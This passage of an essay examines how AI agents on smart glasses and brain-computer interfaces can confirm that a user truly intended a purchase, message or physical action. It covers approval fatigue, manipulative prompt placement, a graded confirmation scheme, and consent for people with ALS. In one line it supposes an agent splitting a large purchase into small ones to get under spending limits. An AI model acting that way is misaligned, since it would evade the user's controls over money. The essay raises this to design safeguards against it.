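In the laboratory, 12 people used it to make notes from a receipt, draft an email about a printed paper, look up a book and control a lamp. They succeeded in 85% of tasks, compared with 98% when the glasses only answered questions and people did the work on their phones. With so few people, that difference could be due to chance. The receipt task had the lowest success rate, 58%, mostly because the system misread small print. One participant said that you "always have to double check".

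Four of the researchers then used VisionClaw in their own lives, for 555 interactions over 55 days of use in total. They were happy to let it handle low-stakes tasks, but didn't trust it to make purchases or email important contacts unless they checked on a screen first. They also found it hard to tell whether a task was still running or had silently failed, which makes tasks harder to cancel.

These four people built the system and knew its weaknesses, so they may have been more patient than other users, or more suspicious. The study also didn't measure how often the agent acted on speech that wasn't meant for it. But their preference for a screen is still significant, because they had good reason to want glasses to work without one.

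Commercial agents set a similar threshold. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, to ask before taking actions with real-world consequences, such as purchases, and required users to watch while it did certain tasks, such as sending email. Anthropic's browser agent, which the company began testing a month later, asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. These agents took typed instructions, so their confirmations mainly caught mistakes in carrying out a request. Glasses that read the body need the same prompts to establish that the user made a request.

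### Approval by habit

A prompt protects people only if they read it. In 2010, Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell published a field experiment in which 80,000 users of a privacy program saw different versions of a consent dialog. People accepted the dialog more readily the more it looked like an ordinary licence agreement. Böhme and Köpsell concluded that years of such agreements had trained people to accept without thinking.

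Agents that ask about every step seem likely to have the same effect. In 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users approved them out of habit. But at that rate, someone who approved everything without reading would be right most of the time, which is how such habits form.

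Habit can make even a secure button poor evidence. Suppose someone approves 95% of the purchases they want and, without reading, 20% of those they don't. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{intended})}{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{not intended})} = \frac{0.95}{0.20} \approx 5$$

The purchase example in the previous section needed a ratio of 1,600. Better hardware can't make up the difference, because all of those presses are real.

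The most reliable remedy is probably to ask less often. VisionClaw's users averaged 10.1 interactions a day and 3.2 tool uses per interaction, such as opening a web page or reading a file. An agent that asked before every tool use would show about 32 prompts a day. Shopping and communication made up a third of interactions, so asking only once per shopping or communication interaction would cut that to three or four. Many of these interactions were only searches or inbox summaries, so even fewer of those prompts would matter.

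### Signals from other people, and signals that a designer provokes

Besides misreading its user, an agent may read the wrong person, as the model in *GazeAgent* did when it mistook someone else's pouring for the wearer's. A wristband that reads muscle activity largely avoids this because it measures only the arm it is on. An agent that relies on microphones or cameras needs some way to verify who gave a command before it takes a consequential action. Otherwise, a friend could order a pizza as a joke.

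Intent is harder to judge when a signal comes from the user but someone else provoked it. Daring Fireball describes scam apps that opened a surprise purchase prompt on iPhones whose home button was also the fingerprint reader. People reached for the button to escape, and touching it risked approving the purchase. Presence and verification checks would both have passed, because users deliberately touched the button with their own fingers.

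The same trick would be easier with gaze and pinch. Imagine that someone browsing photos pinches 20 times a minute. If a "Buy" prompt appears under their gaze at a random moment and accepts pinches at once, the chance that a pinch meant for the photos lands on it within half a second is roughly

$$\frac{20}{60} \times 0.5 \approx 17\%$$

A designer could cause this by accident, and a dishonest one could exceed 17% by opening the prompt just as the fingers start to close.

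A prompt that ignores all input for its first second would prevent most of these errors. It also helps if the action that approves a payment does nothing else on the device, so that nobody performs it while trying to leave. The operating system, rather than the app or website that receives the money, should draw the prompt and choose its position.

### A graded scheme

The following scheme combines these rules with the evidence on detection errors. No standard prescribes it, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It extends Jacob's practice of requiring a button press for selections that are hard to undo.

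| If the action is | Minimum signal | What the prompt must show | How long approval lasts | How to cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivially undone | One ordinary command, such as gaze with a pinch | No prompt, but the person must be able to notice the result | For that action | Give the opposite command |
| Undone with effort | A command after a start signal, or through two channels | The action and what it affects | For that task | Interrupt at any point, or undo the whole task with one command |
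| Costly, or affects others | An act reserved for approvals, by a verified user | Every detail that could be wrong, such as item, price and payee, or recipient and full text | One or two minutes, and no longer than the details stay the same | Decline, ignore the prompt, or cancel during a short delay before the agent acts |
| Irreversible or physically dangerous | A physical control, which the person must keep holding if anything moves | What will happen and that nobody can undo it; for a machine, a clear view of the moving parts | One action, or only while the person holds the control | Let go, or use a separate stop control within easy reach |

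The time limits are based on judgement rather than measurement. Nobody can undo a sent email either, so the last row is for damage that is both severe and permanent, such as losing the only copy of someone's photos.

Doing nothing never counts as approval in this scheme. A task with several steps needs the level of approval that its most serious step requires, but the agent can do the harmless steps first and ask just before the serious one. Limits should also apply to running totals, as they do for small payments, or an agent could split one large purchase into ten small ones. Ordinary software outside the language model should enforce these rules, as with the fixed payment rule in the previous section.

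If someone in bed turns off a lamp by looking at it and pinching, they can undo a mistake by pinching again, so asking for confirmation first would be absurd. But the proof of intent required depends on what the switch controls and who else is there. The same command could leave a guest in the dark on the stairs, or cut power to a medical device on a smart socket. The agent can't always detect these risks, so the owner should be able to mark certain switches as needing confirmation.

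An email sent on the command "Tell Sara I'll be late" affects another person, so the agent shows the full address and text, or reads them aloud, and waits for the user to press a button on the frame. This would let the user notice if the email was addressed to the wrong Sara. Reading aloud works badly for a long or private message, which should go to the phone's screen, as VisionClaw's users preferred.

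The scheme is too strict for someone who sends five such messages a day, and they would soon press the button by habit. They could instead give standing permission for short messages to a few named people, with a ten-second delay to cancel each one. Software can enforce the list of names and the length limit but can't reliably restrict the topic, so some risk of sending an embarrassing message to a close friend would remain.

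To buy shoes, the wearer first looks at them and pinches to bring up their details. A second command adds them to the basket without charging the wearer. Before paying, the agent shows the shop, model, size, total price and return terms, and the wearer approves by double-pressing the button. A price change cancels the approval.

A daily bus ticket doesn't need new proof of intent every morning. The user could approve one ticket a day, up to €3, from one operator for 30 days. Mistakes could then cost at most €90, which the user knows when they agree. The agent should still announce each ticket, since an unwanted one is easier to refund on the same day.

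Suppose an agent controls a robot arm. When a person looks at a cup, the agent says "the blue cup". Gaze is good enough for choosing the cup because nothing has moved yet. The arm then moves only while the person holds down a switch. It stops if the person lets go or does anything that might be a command to stop, such as shouting or raising a hand.

Stopping isn't always safe. An arm that goes limp while holding hot soup over someone's lap is worse than one that keeps going, so "stop" has to mean holding the load still, and the designer has to work out a safe way to retreat for each task. The held switch is also the part of the scheme that excludes the most people, including many who most need a robot arm.

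## What if the user cannot press a button or speak?

People who can't press a button or speak can still give an agent good evidence of what they want, but it takes them longer, and the system usually has to be fitted to each person. One woman with a brain implant needed about a minute and a half to call her carer at night. Her faster daytime settings would have produced about 245 unintended clicks an hour at night.

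The strongest confirmations described so far, such as a double press on a headset or a held switch, need a working hand. Some people can control only their gaze, a single facial muscle or a brain signal. A bank that accepts only a button press protects them from accidental purchases but also stops them from paying for anything without help. A similar rule could keep them from sending a private message. On a wheelchair, gaze could replace the held switch, but a chair that moves only while the driver looks at a control would stop whenever they checked the pavement ahead.

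A system that reads the body can be very useful even when its signal is imperfect. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Over nearly two years, he used a brain implant at home for more than 3,800 hours and kept a full-time job. He rated 92% of his 183,060 sentences as at least mostly correct. That leaves about 14,600 sentences, so he would need a way to check a message before an agent sent it.

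### How impairments change both kinds of error

In the first section's hypothetical blink detector, commands scored 3 on average. With its threshold at 2, the detector missed 16% of commands and accepted 2.3% of involuntary blinks. If a weak eyelid lowers the average command score to 2, the detector misses half of all commands. If spasms instead double the spread of the involuntary scores, it accepts 16% of involuntary blinks.

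Lowering the threshold to 1 for the person with the weak eyelid brings missed commands back to 16%, but the detector then also accepts 16% of ordinary blinks as commands. A personal setting can balance the two errors, but the person's deliberate blinks are still harder to tell from ordinary ones than they would be with a stronger eyelid.

| Condition | How it can cause false activations | How it can cause missed commands |
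|---|---|---|
| Tremor | The fingers touch and part repeatedly | The hand can't hold a position |
| Tics | A tic can be a complete blink, nod or eyebrow raise | A tic interrupts a command |
| Spasms | A spasm can be stronger than a deliberate movement | The person can't move as intended until it passes |
| Involuntary eye movement | The gaze lands on targets the person didn't choose | The gaze leaves the target before the dwell time ends |
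| Facial palsy | After partial recovery, an eye may close when the person smiles | A weak or one-sided expression doesn't register |
| Fatigue | Drooping eyelids resemble long blinks | Movements become smaller and slower |

These effects follow from how detectors work, but measured rates for each condition are scarce. *Writing Blindly in Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome with A Custom-Made Switch-Operated Voice-Scanning Communicator* describes a case in which one channel failed completely. A 51-year-old woman had been almost entirely paralysed for 15 years. Her eyes moved up and down continuously without her control, which made gaze useless as a signal, but she could still move her left eyebrow and the tip of her left thumb.

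### Asking again until the answer is clear

*SSVEP BCI and Eye Tracking Use by Individuals With Late-Stage ALS* (Peters, Bedrick and colleagues, 2020) describes two men who could barely move and had drooping eyelids and other visual problems. Neither had been able to type with commercial eye trackers, but in the study both men copied words by choosing among four boxes of letters.

Ordinary gaze typing took three selections per letter. In the alternative, Shuffle Speller, the man looked at the box that held his letter. The software then rearranged the letters among the boxes and he looked again, until it gave one letter a probability above 85%. In one version, he looked at flashing lights beside the boxes, and electrodes on his scalp picked up which light he was watching.

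| Average share of selections that were correct | Man aged 45 | Man aged 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gaze typing, 1.2-second dwell | 0% | 29% |
| Ordinary gaze typing, 2.5-second dwell | 0% | 39% |
| Shuffle Speller with gaze | 32% | 49% |
| Shuffle Speller with brain signals | 57% | 65% |

These figures overstate how well the gaze version worked, because they count deleting a mistake as a correct selection. Without deletions, its score falls to 5% for the younger man and 22% for the older man, who did slightly better with the long dwell time, at 28%.

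The software calibrated itself to each man at the start of every session, yet its 85% certainty was far too high on average. The brain-signal version reached 89% and 100% in the men's best sessions and 0% in their worst. On the bad days, one man was unusually tired, the other was ill, and the electrodes recorded poorly. An agent that takes payments from such a user should therefore check the signal each day before relying on any probability.

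Repeating a question helps more if it is reworded so that the correct answer changes. An agent could ask "Shall I send this?" and then "Shall I delete it?", and send the message only after a yes followed by a no, so a signal stuck on "yes" would not send it. But if the agent reads each answer correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets both right only 81% of the time. About one wanted message in five would need another round, and every message would take at least two answers instead of one.

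The choice of code also affects which mistakes a stray blink can cause. *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome* gives the example of one blink for no and two for yes. With that code, the agent would read a single stray blink as no, which is usually safer than mistaking it for yes.

### A baseline that changes overnight

A *personal baseline* is a recording of one person's ordinary signals and deliberate commands, which the software uses to set its thresholds. It can be quick to record. In *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface enables long-term high-performance switch scan spelling*, researchers trained a click detector for one person with ALS on less than 44 minutes of data. The detector worked for 90 days without retraining, and the person spelled a median of 10.2 characters a minute. When the brain signal temporarily weakened, researchers trained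 a replacement detector on less than 15 minutes of new data.

Spontaneous signals should be recorded before deliberate ones. In *Distinguishing intentional from nonintentional actions through eeg and kinematic markers*, researchers recorded healthy participants' blinks in this order so that they wouldn't become conscious of their spontaneous blinking.

A baseline also has to cover the conditions in which the person will use the device. *Implanted brain-computer interface functionality during nighttime in late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* (Leinders, Aarnoutse and colleagues, 2026) studied the woman who called her carer by implant. During the day she clicked by trying to tap her fingers. The researchers found the 245 clicks an hour by running the daytime software on 86 hours of recordings from 17 nights when she wasn't using the implant.

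They then built a night mode. Her carers taped her eyes shut at night to protect them, so it couldn't use a screen. She took her timing from her ventilator:

1. Before switching on the night mode, she tried to move her hand three times during a 30-second calibration.
2. To call, she tried to move her hand for one four-second breath and rested for the next.
3. She repeated this until the software had detected about 11 well-timed changes in her brain signal, which took roughly a minute and a half.

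Her carers logged 337 nights, with false calls on 8% and missed calls on 15%. Nights with missed calls had 2.4 on average, so roughly one attempted call in five failed. The researchers shortened the sequence to 10 repetitions to reduce missed calls, but there were two false calls the next night. They went back to 11 because she preferred missed calls to false ones.

After about a year and a half, her illness had made communication so hard that the carers could no longer find out whether she had intended a call. She stopped using the night mode in October 2022. An agent's provider would have to plan for this kind of decline from the start, with regular recalibration and someone to help with it.

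### What the other substitutes cost

The simplest adjustment is a longer dwell time. Raising it from 1.2 to 2.5 seconds adds almost 20 seconds to a five-letter word if each letter takes three selections, and Peters and colleagues' younger participant still typed nothing correctly. A longer dwell time doesn't always improve accuracy, either. In *GaVe*, a test of a gaze-controlled vending machine, errors fell as the dwell time rose from 0.5 to 1 second, then increased at 1.2 seconds. *Writing with the Eyes* suggests 0.6 seconds as a starting point for tuning, but it tested only adults without disabilities.

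Confirming with a second body channel is faster if the person has one. The woman with uncontrolled eye movements might choose with her thumb and confirm with her eyebrow. But this takes extra effort from muscles that tire easily, and one spasm could set off both signals.

A delay with an easy cancel asks nothing of the person when the agent is right. But the delay has to suit their slowest signal:

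$$\text{delay} \ge t_{\text{notice}} + n \times t_{\text{signal}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts the person may need. Someone who takes 30 seconds to hear and understand the announcement, and 90 seconds to signal, needs three and a half minutes for two attempts. If each attempt has an independent one-in-five chance of failing, both fail 4% of the time. The delay is acceptable for sending an email but far too long for controlling a moving wheelchair.

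Since silence doesn't count as approval, the delay should be used only for actions the person has allowed in advance. A weak signal should be enough to cancel an action, but if spasms keep causing cancellations, the agent should pause and ask instead.

For rare, large decisions, a trusted helper can check what the user wants. These checks take little time over a year, but the user has to wait for the helper and reveal the decision to them. This would work poorly for everyday messages, particularly any about the helper.

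### An imagined keyword

A start signal needn't involve a muscle. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) showed in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* that implants in the brain's motor cortex can pick up sentences that people only imagine saying. With a 50-word vocabulary, the software got between 14% and 33% of the words wrong for three participants. This spares people the effort of trying to speak, but it could also reveal private thoughts.

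To prevent that, the researchers had the system suppress all output until it detected an imagined keyword, "chittychittybangbang". They tested it with one 68-year-old woman with ALS, who imagined saying each of 40 sentences twice, once with the keyword in front and once without. The system correctly responded or stayed silent in 79 of the 80 trials (98.75%, 95% confidence interval 93.23% to 99.97%).

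This is a very good result for a first test, and much better than the finger snap result described earlier, though the conditions were easier. The score measures only whether the system produced output, so the words could still be wrong. Even if none of the 40 sentences without the keyword had unlocked it, the true rate of false unlocking could still be about 7%. The software was also set up for the keyword to appear half the time, whereas most inner speech in daily life wouldn't include it. The woman still had partial use of her limbs. Another participant could move only his eyes, but he didn't take part in this test.

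Hearing the keyword might also unlock the system, because Kunz and colleagues found that heard words produce similar activity in the same brain areas. In *Don't put words in my mouth*, Schippers, Vansteensel and colleagues (2025) recorded five people's brain activity while they spoke syllables aloud and while they listened to a woman say them. Software trained only on the speaking task classified 37% of the heard syllables as the listener's own speech, or 21% after a correction for changes in the resting signal. All five people could speak normally and had electrodes for epilepsy treatment, so the rates may differ for paralysed users. A visitor's remark still shouldn't be able to place an order. Training the software on listening and rest as well as speaking may help prevent this, since software trained on all three told them apart about 91% of the time.

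### Consent given with the eyes

Clinicians first have to establish whether a movement is an answer. University Hospital Southampton's *the mental capacity act and clinical decisions* describes a case that resembles Ryle's twitch and wink. A patient's family said that he blinked on request and squeezed his wife's hand, but the clinicians saw only reflexes and no reliable communication.

One standard test, the Coma Recovery Scale, uses six questions with known answers, such as "Am I touching my ear?" According to *Mindsight*, the patient must answer all six correctly to show accurate communication. Someone answering yes or no at random would have a 1 in 64 chance of doing so. A patient who can communicate can also fail the test on a bad day, so *Conscious While Being Considered in an Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome for 20 Years* recommends at least five assessments within a short period,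 such as two weeks. An agent could ask a few such questions each morning.

Correct answers show that the channel works, but they don't show that the person understands a contract. *Brain Computer Interfaces and Communication Disabilities* warns that people often confuse the ability to communicate with the ability to make decisions. Peters and colleagues checked both by having the men go through the consent documents, answer yes/no questions to show that they understood, and then tell a relative or carer to sign for them. For the brain-implant trial in *Watch, Imagine, Attempt*, a family member and an independent witness attested to consent given by eye movement.

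Courts have accepted such signals for life-and-death decisions. In *Re AK (Medical Treatment: Consent)* (2001), a 19-year-old who could move only one eyelid asked his doctors to switch off his ventilator once he had been unable to communicate for two weeks. The Family Division in England upheld his request, but said that judges and doctors must examine such consent critically when communication is so difficult, and make sure that an advance decision still represents the patient's wishes. The same concern applies to a standing permission for an agent, which could outlast the user's ability to cancel it.

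Finding out what such a user wants takes time. Stephensons' *Communication technology can enable a person's wishes and feelings to be sought* describes a judge who spent 90 minutes with a young man in hospital. The man's solicitor turned the pages of a communication book, and the man blinked at what he wanted to say. The judge then decided it was in the man's best interests to go home to his mother, as he wished.

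In its *decreto 12 marzo 2012*, Italy's Tribunale di Varese heard the case of a man with ALS who could write with his eyes but couldn't sign a will. The judge ruled that denying him a will because of his illness would be discrimination. His sister managed his affairs and offered to act for him, but she was also an heir, so the judge appointed a lawyer. The lawyer had to watch him write the will on his screen, then photograph it, copy it by hand, sign for him and file a copy with the court.

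An agent could copy much of this procedure by saving the exact text the user approved and choosing a helper who gains nothing from the decision. The decree's one weak point is that it relied on the man's sister to tell the judge if he changed his mind, even if she would lose the inheritance as a result. A user should be able to withdraw approval without going through anyone who benefits from it.

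### Who should set the threshold?

The case for letting users decide is that they live with the consequences of both missed commands and false ones. Someone who can't call for help may lie in pain until morning, and an outsider can't easily say how many false calls are worth accepting to prevent that. People without disabilities take small risks with their money every day. A provider that refuses a slower or less certain signal denies that freedom to people who can't give any other.

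Providers can reply that users can't see rare errors. A bank can measure false payments across thousands of customers, but a single customer may not experience one until it empties their account. The bank may also have to refund the payment. A dependent user may not choose freely, since a carer who wants easier access to the account could pressure them to lower the threshold.

But the provider also has an incentive to be too strict, because it bears the loss from some false activations and from hardly any missed commands. The night-mode study suggests a better way to divide the decision. The woman chose to have fewer false calls, but her carers also had a say because they had to get up to answer them. Users should set the balance between false activations and missed commands when the loss would be mostly their own, within a spending limit if necessary. When a mistake could injure or expose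 someone else, the provider can require stronger proof that a command is deliberate, but it should then offer a way to give that proof that the user is physically able to complete, even if it takes several minutes.
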